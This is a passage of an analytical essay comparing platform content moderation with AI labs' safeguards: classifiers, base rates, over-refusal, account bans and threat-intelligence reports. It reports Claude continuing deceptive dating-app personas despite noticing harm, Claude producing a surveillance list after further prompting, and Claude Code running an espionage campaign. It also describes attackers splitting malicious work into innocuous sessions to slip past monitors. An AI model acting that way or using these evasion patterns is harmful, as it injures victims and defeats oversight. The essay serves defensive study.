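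The 40% can't be the average rate at which one employee agreed with another. The staff could only report an image or not report it, so even if the twelve split six against six on every image, the average pair would agree about 45% of the time. Willner may instead have meant the share of images on which all twelve gave the same answer. In that case, the individuals were more accurate than the figure suggests. If twelve people are each right just under 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all twelve will agree on about 40% of images, and any two of them will agree on about 86%.

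On that reading, at least one experienced person still disagreed with the others on six images out of ten, in a category that most people would expect to be easy to judge.

Willner contrasted this with his experience with GPT-4, which OpenAI staff could use from August 2022, months before the public. He and a few engineers gave the model a written policy and asked it to classify content. Within a week or two, its labels matched his more than 90% of the time. This figure is also a recollection, and no published test set supports it. It also measures something different from the Facebook figure, since it compares one model with one man, who presumably knew the policy well. If pairs of the twelve employees really did agree about 86% of the time, the gap between people and the model is small.

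OpenAI published a more modest comparison in August 2023. According to Just Security, OpenAI found that GPT-4 labelled content about as well as people with light training, but less well than experienced, well-trained moderators. Willner also had reason to be enthusiastic, because when he gave the talk he was already developing small moderation models of the kind his company, Zentropi, now makes.

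Values and sorting are harder to separate than Willner suggests. When Facebook first sent nudity review to contractors in India, the rules told them to remove a list of specific things and anything else "sexually explicit". They began deleting pictures of people kissing and holding hands. Willner presents this as a failure of shared understanding, which it was, but whether a kiss is explicit is also a question of values. A more precise rule would have made the decisions consistent by imposing the head office's answer. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, it also changed what users could post without any improvement in sorting. Willner expects people to fight more about values as sorting gets better, because the choice of values will then have more effect.

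### The same steps at a lab

A lab's written rules are its usage policy. Anthropic tests its policy before violations occur by asking outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health to try difficult prompts, and then judging the model's answers. Before the 2024 American election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism, to test when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote.

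Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that each check for one kind of violation during a conversation. Their results can lead to outcomes other than removal. If a user seems to be trying to produce spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. Anthropic can also act against the account. Its description of this process doesn't include an appeal step, though customers may still be able to ask for a review. A person whose request Claude refuses has no deleted post to recover and can rephrase the question.

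*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used labelled examples to build a classifier for categories such as hate and self-harm. The company divided some categories by severity, so that a call to kill members of a group counted separately from an insulting stereotype. This also reduced disagreement among the outside workers who labelled the examples.

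Much of the method was quality control that platform managers would recognise. OpenAI's researchers held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and then rewrote the instructions. They also audited the annotators. They found that checking random examples was nearly useless, because violations were so rare that an annotator who marked everything as harmless would have scored very well. For each category, auditors instead checked ten examples that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored as likely violations.

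To find mislabelled examples, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They audited some of the cases where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed cases.

Willner was already at OpenAI, but he isn't among the paper's eight authors. They mention YouTube's and Reddit's moderation systems in one sentence, so they knew of the platforms' work, but the paper doesn't show how much they took from it. OpenAI's use of outside labour is a closer parallel to the platforms' practice. In January 2023, as Just Security recounts, TIME reported that a contractor in Kenya had labelled tens of thousands of passages for the company, including graphic descriptions of child abuse and torture.

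Precision is the share of items the classifier flags that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging an item usually raises precision and lowers recall. Markov and colleagues summarised this trade-off in a single number, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They compared their classifier with Perspective, an established tool for detecting toxic comments.

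On OpenAI's own test set, the new classifier scored 0.80 for hate against Perspective's 0.69, and 0.74 for violence against 0.52. Perspective scored higher, 0.98 to 0.93, on toxic comments from a set published by Jigsaw, the group behind it. Markov and colleagues expected this because each tool did best on examples labelled by its own definitions. A high score shows that a classifier agrees with a particular rule, so it is of little use to a company with a different rule. OpenAI gave outside developers free access to its classifiers in August 2022 (OpenAI, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022), so many of them were applying OpenAI's definitions to their own products.

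### Models that read the rule

A classifier of this kind learns from examples that people have labelled, not from the text of the policy. It estimates what the policy prohibits from what the labelled violations have in common. If policy staff change the policy, annotators have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier. Willner complained that such a system only predicts what a human reviewer would have done, so it copies the reviewers' inconsistencies too.

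A large language model can take both the policy and the text to judge as input. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to write rules with such a model. Policy experts draft a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its choice. They then look for ambiguity in the rule, rewrite it and repeat the test.

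In an example reproduced by Search Engine Journal, a reviewer labelled a text as promoting non-violent harm, while GPT-4 found no violation of the policy on illicit behaviour. GPT-4's explanation helps the expert see which words in the policy were unclear. Willner argued that a model's explanation can help someone improve the wording even though it may not describe how the model reached the label.

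OpenAI claimed this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. The post's acknowledgments include both Willner, a platform policy writer, and Todor Markov, a machine-learning researcher, so this is one of the better-documented cases of people from the two fields contributing to the same tool.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two models that anyone can download and use with their own rules. They are public counterparts of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The company developed the release with ROOST, where Vinay Rao now works. The table gives the main results from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

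| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1 on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

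The first column understates how accurately the model judges a single policy. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. If there were five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

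OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reading the policy. Conventional classifiers therefore suit a stable rule with many known violations, while policy-reading models suit a rule that has just changed or a harm that has just appeared, though they take more time and computing power.

Willner has since worked on lowering the cost. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with nine billion parameters that reads a policy and a text and returns a one or a zero. Samidh Chakrabarti ran civic integrity at Meta, so both lead authors learned about the problem at a social media platform. They trained the model on contradictory examples, in which the same post might count as hate speech under a strict policy and as acceptable under a lenient one. The model could only get both right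 by reading the policy.

The method depends on unambiguous rules. The researchers wrote a policy, had a language model reword it without changing the meaning, and used a GPT-4-based tool to label the same content under both versions. They examined the disagreements, clarified the policy and repeated the process until the labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. This shows that one tool applies two wordings consistently, which is weaker evidence of clear rules than agreement between people.

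In the researchers' own tests, CoPE scored an F1 of 91% on hate speech, against 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, and the two tied at 88% on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%, because GPT-4o caught only 17% of the violations. CoPE may have done better partly because it was trained on policies written in the same style as those in the test. The two models tied at 84% on a public set of hate speech examples from another source.

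Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out rules that would require a reviewer to judge whether a claim is true or what its author intended. That made the experiment cleaner, but it limits how well the results apply to an AI lab, where whether a request for an email that convincingly looks like it came from a bank is misuse depends almost entirely on what the user intends.

### Rare violations and false alarms

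As with the detectors for GPT-2's output, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of all conversations that break the rule. Let r be the detection rate, the share of violations that the classifier flags (the same thing as recall), and f the false alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Out of all conversations, a share pr are correctly flagged violations and a share (1 − p)f are false alarms. Precision is the first as a fraction of both:

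precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 breaks a particular rule, which makes 1,000 violations. A classifier that detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations would catch 950 violations, but it would also flag about 100,000 conversations that broke no rule. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be real violations.

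Suppose a second reviewer, human or machine, looks only at the flagged conversations, with r = 95% and f = 1%. This reviewer correctly flags about 903 of the 950 violations and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the false alarms, so precision rises to about 47%. But the system now misses about 98 violations instead of 50, and the second reviewer has to examine about 101,000 conversations.

The real base rates that Markov and colleagues reported were higher. In a sample of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Applying the same invented error rates to those figures shows how much depends on p:

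| Base rate | Violations in 100 million | Precision after the classifier | Precision after the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (self-harm) | 40,000 | 28% | 97% |
| 0.017% (hateful threats) | 17,000 | 14% | 94% |
| 0.001% (invented case) | 1,000 | 0.9% | 47% |

These results assume that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. The conversations a classifier wrongly flags tend to be difficult, such as a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about overdoses, and the second reviewer may get them wrong too. If the second reviewer wrongly upholds 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, precision in the invented case falls from 47% to about 8%. Two models trained on the same labels would be especially likely to make the same errors.

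OpenAI uses a two-stage arrangement like this for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first flag content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then judges it against the detailed policy. OpenAI says that in some recent launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. The company often starts a launch with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns how people use the product, so early users are likely to see the most false alarms.

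How precise a classifier needs to be depends on the action taken when it flags someone. Making an answer more cautious does little harm to a person flagged by mistake, but closing their account does much more. At 47% precision, more than half the closures would be mistakes.

Platforms make similar errors, and better models may reduce them. When Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI in moderation, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, provided the proposals met Meta's stated goals (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

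### Sharks and over-refusal

Some false alarms come from the chatbot itself, when it refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. This is called over-refusal. Willner recalled that ChatGPT wouldn't tell people facts about sharks at launch. OpenAI had trained it not to help plan violence or describe it graphically, and the model also applied that training to questions about dangerous animals. Willner switched from sharks to bears halfway through the story, so the details may be unreliable.

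He used the story to argue that alignment has the same sorting problem as moderation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they approve of. In the AI feedback variant, another model judges the answers. Either way, Willner said, somebody has to sort good answers from bad ones. If the people sorting them disagree or misread the instructions, the model learns from their inconsistent or mistaken judgments.

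The labs' methods partly support him. OpenAI now trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, an approach it calls deliberative alignment, so the wording affects how the chatbot behaves as well as what the classifiers flag. At Anthropic, when the safeguards team finds harmful outputs, it can ask the training teams to update the reward models that score Claude's answers.

The shark story is weaker support, because perfect sorting might not have prevented the problem. Markov and colleagues found that an early version of their classifier marked the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and that it could make the same mistake with "all immigrants". In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful. The labels could all have been right, but the classifier had seen the phrase mostly in hateful sentences and learned to react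 to the phrase itself.

To address this, OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples that paired insults with the names of groups and also with harmless objects such as a blanket. The average score for detecting hate rose from 0.42 to 0.55. A model trained on many refusals about violence and few friendly questions about predators could easily make the shark mistake in the same way. A wider range of examples might have helped, but more careful reviewers would not have.

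The argument also assumes that a competent person can recognise a good answer. People usually can when judging hate speech, but less often when judging the long proofs and large programs that make scalable oversight necessary. Platforms had less need for scalable oversight because their reviewers could usually understand the posts.

Anthropic has tried to reduce over-refusal on sensitive subjects by consulting experts. It worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm. The aim was to keep Claude from refusing outright or misreading what the person meant.

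### Should there be a yes-or-no gate at all?

*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an unsigned essay from Forum AI, goes further than Willner and argues that the labs have inherited the wrong question. Forum AI evaluates chatbots' answers with the help of outside experts. The essay's author used to work on Meta's generative AI safety team. Forum AI's co-founder Robbie Goldfarb also worked on AI trust and safety at Meta, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), but he can't be the author, because the essay calls him a colleague.

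According to the essay, platforms spent fifteen years asking whether each post should stay up or come down. Because those were the only two options, every dispute became a fight about censorship. A chatbot writes its answer while the user waits, so the useful question is what the answer should contain. The essay therefore recommends using checks on incoming requests mainly to understand what the person needs, putting most of the effort into training the model to respond well, and keeping checks on the finished answer as a last resort. A yes-or-no check still makes sense for a bot with a narrow job, such as customer service for a restaurant, which has no reason to write a screenplay.

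The essay oversimplifies when it treats moderation on the platforms as a choice between leaving a post up and taking it down. By its own account, Facebook and Instagram set different standards for hosting a post, ranking it, recommending it and accepting it as an advertisement, so they can host a post but decline to recommend it.

The proposal for chatbots fits what labs have started to do. Anthropic's steering of answers and its work with ThroughLine both change what Claude says without blocking the conversation. Safety Reasoner sorts outputs into detailed categories so OpenAI can choose a suitable response to each. But someone still has to do the sorting, and Goldfarb's proposed test is itself a yes-or-no decision about whether an answer falls within the range that qualified experts would consider reasonable. Experts would have to agree on where that range ends, and twelve trained people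 at Facebook couldn't agree about much plainer cases.

The base-rate formula complicates the idea of a last resort. Suppose better training prevents nine out of ten violations in the invented case above, leaving 100 in 100 million conversations. The classifier catches 95 of them and still raises about 100,000 false alarms, so its precision drops from nearly 1% to about 0.1%. Far less harm gets through, which supports the author's emphasis on training. But almost everyone the final check stops would be innocent, and a lab would have to decide whether catching those 95 cases justified stopping them, which it probably wouldn't for rude answers but might for help with a biological weapon.

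Asking what a good answer would contain works best for Forum AI's subjects, such as politics and mental health, where the answer itself can do harm. It works less well against deliberate misuse. A fraudster who asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice should get the same well-written reminder as an honest bookkeeper, and an expert couldn't tell the two apart without knowing who is asking and what else they have been doing.

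## Finding abuse, banning accounts and investigating organised actors

A safeguards team has to look beyond a single request to the account that sent it to tell a fraudster from an honest bookkeeper. Anthropic described how it does this in the August 2025 post that also listed its safeguards team's disciplines. OpenAI has written mainly about the people it caught. Most of the steps have a counterpart in trust and safety, but they work differently when the evidence is a private conversation rather than a public post.

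### From an upload to a closed account

Suppose someone opens a Claude account to run a romance scam. He uploads a stranger's photographs and asks for a matching dating profile, then for affectionate messages in four languages.

Anthropic compares the hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, as platforms have done since Microsoft donated PhotoDNA. The scammer's pictures are stolen but not abusive, so this check does not flag them. Labs use the technique almost unchanged, but it covers less of the danger there than on platforms, because much of what an abuser wants from a chatbot is newly written text. Anthropic describes doing this only for the products it runs itself, not for software that other companies build on Claude.

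Classifiers check conversations for signs of fraud. Social media platforms began by checking posts as they were published, which Forum AI's essay describes as the first instinct of any new safety team. A lab can check both when the user sends a prompt and when the model answers. Anthropic's classifiers have to read trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) without using too much computing power or bothering too many innocent people.

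The timing of the second check matters more for chatbots than it did for social media platforms. According to Forum AI, most teams show the user an answer while the check is still running, because most answers are fine. A platform that takes down a post after an hour still protects everyone who would have seen it later, but a chatbot's answer has one reader, who may have copied it before the check finishes.

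If a classifier suspects a scam, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer or stop it. The closest practice on social media is to leave a post up but not recommend it, which also limits the harm without confronting the user. The scammer may get a blander message and never learn why, or he may notice and go elsewhere. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one platform giving virologists covert access to Claude used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

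Anthropic combines the automatic checks with human review. A moderator at a social network mostly judges single posts, but a scammer's Claude account can hold hundreds of long conversations, so a person or a program has to summarise them first. When Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for hacking, it started from a written summary of each account's activity (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). Unlike the moderator, though, the reviewer can read the scammer's own instructions, which may explain exactly what the messages are for.

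Anthropic next looks for a pattern of violations across the account. It may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. Closure is the oldest tool in trust and safety, but it is a somewhat weaker penalty on a chatbot than on a social network, because a banned chatbot user can switch to another writing tool without losing followers or contacts.

Many banned users also come back. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The people behind the virologists' platform regained access within days of their ban in May 2026. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it had traced to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts and ban them all together. It also builds detectors based on a group's habits, and it can require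 proof of identity when an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic does not serve. Payment companies have long had to take similar measures.

The August 2025 description ends with account closure. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* includes further steps, describing the work of Jacob Klein's team as a cycle. Investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers and policies. When relevant, they also share the findings with governments, other companies and the public.

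Platforms were slow to share leads on organised abuse with one another, but labs and platforms now share them with each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts that translated and wrote messages for a romance scam on X, Facebook, Instagram and LINE. OpenAI banned the accounts and told other companies, and Meta then traced the activity to what looked like a new scam compound in Cambodia. In a separate case, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts after a lead from Meta.

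### What a private conversation hides

Platforms learned not to rely on the words in a post, because people misspelled slurs, hid text in pictures and changed their code words every week. Forum AI's essay recounts how platform staff came to rely on behaviour instead, so that a misinformation classifier might barely use a post's content and focus on how fast, and in what pattern, accounts were resharing it.

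Nobody reshares content within a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot. Forum AI concludes that labs rely on content to find abuse far more than social media platforms did, although it accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic have found useful signals in account behaviour.

A case from April 2026 shows how much abuse a lab can miss. Anthropic labels each group of abusers with a number beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group". GTG-15001 was an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised that all the profiles were human, but about three-quarters were Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep talking. The studio also hired people to make video calls, which Claude could not do.

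The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, it identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on. A dating site that hosted the profiles would have had other evidence, such as thousands of accounts that all steered people towards buying credits. Anthropic could see the volume and the accounts behind it, most of which ran through Chinese reseller networks. It says it often disrupts such accounts through its general measures against account abuse.

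Labs also see evidence that platforms rarely could. The Bangladeshi operator wrote in his notes that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, but named their employers in the chat. Anthropic can see people planning an operation and choosing its targets before they publish anything.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about its position between the companies that supply email and hosting and the platforms that distribute the content. One set of ChatGPT accounts wrote short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. From the comments alone, OpenAI might have attributed the work to Spamouflage, a Chinese network well known for its social media activity. But the same accounts had also written long anti-American articles in Spanish, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador had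 published, some with a Chinese company in the byline. A platform that saw only the comments would not have known about the articles.

Forum AI's point therefore holds best for a classifier that reads one conversation at a time. An investigator who can read everything an account has written can no longer see how content is reshared, but may have a nearly complete record of the plan. It is difficult, however, for the investigator to know which accounts to open.

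### Clio and hierarchical summarisation

People who know that labs are monitoring them split their work into pieces. One Iranian group divided the building of malware and fake login pages into harmless-looking web development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the same work arrived in small sessions. A cell in Yemen split up its work on software for guided rockets in the same way. A procurement manager in Moscow trying to get round European export controls had little need to do so, because price requests and tender documents are ordinary business.

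Anthropic uses Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic, to look for patterns without starting from a suspect. If a thousand accounts each asked for one enthusiastic comment about the same candidate for mayor, no single request would break a rule, but the group would stand out. Anthropic could then see some of the coordination that a social media platform would have seen in the posts.

Grouping by topic protects privacy but also limits what the tool can find. An account that violates a rule in an unusual way may not resemble enough others to form a group. Conversations from the fake dating apps might have been grouped with ordinary companion chats, because their subject and tone were much the same.

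Hierarchical summarisation looks for concerns about a whole account. A model summarises each interaction, and a second pass reads the summaries together. Anthropic uses this method to watch for possible cyberattacks and for abuse of computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by itself. Tests before the feature's launch had shown that it could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic added new detection methods and the option of switching the feature off for suspicious accounts.

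On Monday, an account might ask for code that fills in sign-up forms, on Tuesday for 200 short biographies of invented people, and on Wednesday for a program that posts messages at irregular intervals. Each request has an innocent explanation, but summaries of all three, read together, suggest a network of fake accounts.

Some arithmetic shows why weak evidence adds up. Let L be how many times more likely a session is to look the way it does if the account is abusive than if it is innocent. After n independent sessions:

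odds of abuse = starting odds × Lⁿ

Suppose 1 in 100,000 accounts is abusive, and each session on an account is 1.5 times as likely to occur if the account is abusive as if it is not, so L = 1.5. After one session, the chance that the account is abusive is still about 0.0015%. After 20 sessions it is about 3%, and after 30 it is about 66%. A classifier that judges each session separately would have no reason to flag any of them.

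Real sessions aren't independent, so evidence builds more slowly than it would if they were. A company that tests websites might send 30 requests that all look slightly suspicious for the same innocent reason. Summaries also lose detail. If the first pass describes a request for fake biographies as "creative writing", the second pass can't detect possible abuse from that summary.

Anthropic also looks for abuse by comparing an account's activity with typical use, to spot signs such as sudden spikes, and by checking its own records against published reports on hackers and fraudsters. Its staff watch social media, messaging services and hacker forums where abusers talk.

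### Estimating how much abuse there is

Platforms measured the prevalence of abuse to check whether their enforcement was working, since the number of accounts closed can rise because abuse is growing or because detection has improved. Anthropic also monitors traffic to learn how common particular harms are, which is difficult because violations are rare.

The simple method is to count violations in a random sample. If 1 conversation in 100,000 breaks a rule, a sample of a million would contain about ten violations. Chance would typically move that count by about three either way, so the estimate would often be wrong by about a third. The typical error, as a share of the true figure, is about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of violations in the sample. Halving the error would therefore require reading four million conversations. At the thousand decisions a day that Willner described,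 one reviewer would need a thousand working days to read the first million.

A model can read that many conversations but makes errors of its own. The hypothetical classifier from the discussion of base rates, which wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, would make violations of this rule look about 100 times as common as they are. Someone would have to check a sample of the flagged conversations and correct the estimate.

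Published counts of banned accounts are a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They chose these accounts from a larger number because the records had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The rise reflects a change in what Anthropic caught, and possibly in what people were doing.

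### Threat intelligence reports

Platforms that removed networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour also published reports on them, often with a judgement about where each network came from. AI labs have adopted the practice, and OpenAI says it was the first to do so, in early 2024.

The investigations use kinds of evidence familiar from social media. OpenAI looks at when accounts are active, the language of their prompts and whether text from ChatGPT appears elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a case from early 2026 in which investigators matched one batch of generated comments to tweets from six accounts on X. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account and a French advertising agency. The coordination was not visible in the private conversations, but part of the evidence was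 that the sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

The two labs write up their cases differently. OpenAI's February 2025 report describes many of its cases under the headings "Actor", "Behavior", "Completions" and "Impact". The first three closely match Stamos's grid, with "completions" (the text a model produces) in place of content. OpenAI doesn't say where it got the format, but the similarity seems unlikely to be a coincidence. The operations have joking names such as "Peer Review" and "Sponsored Discontent".

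Anthropic's September 2026 report draws more on computer security. It follows each operation through the stages of an attack and often ends with indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and domain names that other defenders can look for. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Of its nine influence cases, Anthropic put one in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. It did not rate the ninth, in which people supplied Russian state media. The category four operation had its own distribution through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

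The table counts the cases in five reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had ten, four of them probably from China, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* also gives a total of ten for Anthropic's August 2025 report, which described a shop for stolen payment cards and a romance scam bot. The February 2026 figures come from the contents of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

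| Report | Cases | Types |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | 8 | 3 influence operations, 3 scams or employment frauds, 1 surveillance, 1 cyber |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | Influence operations, cyber espionage, social engineering, employment fraud and scams |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 10 | Mostly cybercrime and fraud, including data extortion, card theft, romance scams and false identities |
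| OpenAI, February 2026 | 8 | 4 influence operations, 3 scams, 1 "virtual targeting" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 43 | 10 surveillance, 9 influence operations, 7 distillation, 6 conventional weapons, 5 cyber, 5 biology, 1 scam |

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The seven cases are seven Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of doing this covertly. Social media platforms had no equivalent problem, but the methods of catching distillation, such as finding networks of fake accounts and stolen credit cards, are standard anti-fraud work.

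In OpenAI's two February reports, 13 of the 16 cases were influence operations or scams, both familiar to investigators at social media platforms. The same two categories account for 10 of Anthropic's 43 cases. These counts are better evidence of what each company's investigators thought worth a long inquiry than of how people misuse ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it says they aren't typical misuse. A lab that publishes one scam case may also have closed thousands of scammers' accounts. If the counts do reflect what investigators thought worth pursuing, Anthropic's team has moved further from the concerns of social media than OpenAI's has.

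Anthropic was also fairly open about failures. Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese officials on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another case it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Some of the labs' leads come from outside their own systems. Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and a Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI.

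### The GTG-1002 espionage case

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The attackers had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Claude had carried out much of the operation itself.

Guru and colleagues explain that the group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on Kali Linux, an operating system that includes security testing tools. It connected other open-source tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of letting a model use outside software. Claude could then run commands, read the output and choose the next step, whereas an ordinary chatbot user would have to ask for an attack script, run it and paste back the result. Claude searched for weaknesses, exploited them, moved from one machine to others on the same network, and chose and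 gathered data to steal.

Hackers had used AI before GTG-1002. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims. Anthropic considered GTG-1002 different because the group had built software around the model that linked the steps of an attack, so that the stages could run without a person at each one.

Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other hackers using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into 14 broad tactics and hundreds of techniques. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low risk used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have picked out GTG-1002.

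Anthropic's own risk score gave the case 100 out of 100, against an average of 46.8. The score adds three parts: how threatening the person or group is, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Anthropic chose addition so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a high score. Anthropic says the scores measure how worrying a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

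One reason for caution about this evidence is that outsiders can't inspect the conversations behind Anthropic's account. Another is that the score of 100 partly reflects the formula's design, which rewards a large contribution by the model and so gives a high score to a group that handed the model most of the work. Guru and colleagues tested for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. That doesn't test their main claim, that the way hackers organise their AI agents separates the most dangerous from the rest. ATT&CK has no entries for such organisation, so they couldn't measure it across the 832 accounts, and the claim relies heavily on evidence from one group.

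Anthropic's later cases partly support the claim. By September 2026 its investigators had found similar methods among Russian spies, criminals and a lone French-speaking activist, some of whom used attack software that anyone can download. But people still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

Outside confirmation best answers doubts of this kind, and some later cases have it. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on the hotel WiFi attacks that Anthropic attributed to a Russian group. A 2023 description of a surveillance company's product by the journalism network Forbidden Stories closely matched what Anthropic saw on Claude three years later. Guru and colleagues' account of GTG-1002 relies on Anthropic's own records. Those records are good evidence of what Claude did, since they include its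 commands, but weaker evidence of who gave the orders and how much damage followed.

### What stays out of sight

A lab can monitor only how its own models are used. In the "Peer Review" case, OpenAI banned people who had used ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring protests in the West. The code ran on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, with a warrant requirement switched off. Anthropic's ban ended his design work, but the system kept running because it used models installed on local machines.

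Removing a network from a platform, by contrast, usually removes its posts too. A lab's ban works well against an operation that needs a constant supply of new text, as the fake dating apps did, but badly against one that needed help only to build something.

Many groups now use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Each lab sees only part of such an operation, which is the strongest practical reason for labs to share leads.

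Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the lab does not keep their prompts or answers. Hospitals and banks might have good reasons to want this. Investigators then have little to read afterwards and cannot summarise an account's activity over several weeks. The virologists' platform hid its content behind such a service, and after the ban its users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Stolen credentials make abuse appear to come from legitimate customers, as when the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on other people's API keys, the passwords that let software use Claude.

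The last gap is in measuring harm. Anthropic can see an influence operation while someone is building it, but once the operation goes live, Anthropic depends on public posts and other companies to learn whether anybody believed the articles. OpenAI could not find any online trace of some comments that its banned users had written. A platform can roughly measure the damage by counting how many people saw a post, while a lab often has a complete draft but doesn't know what happened to it.

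### The privacy objection

To make these methods work better, a company has to read more of its users' conversations. People tell chatbots things about their illnesses, debts and marriages that they would not post publicly, whereas moderators at social networks spent much of their time on material that users had chosen to show to others. Hierarchical summarisation connects everything a person has asked, which would especially worry users who care about privacy.

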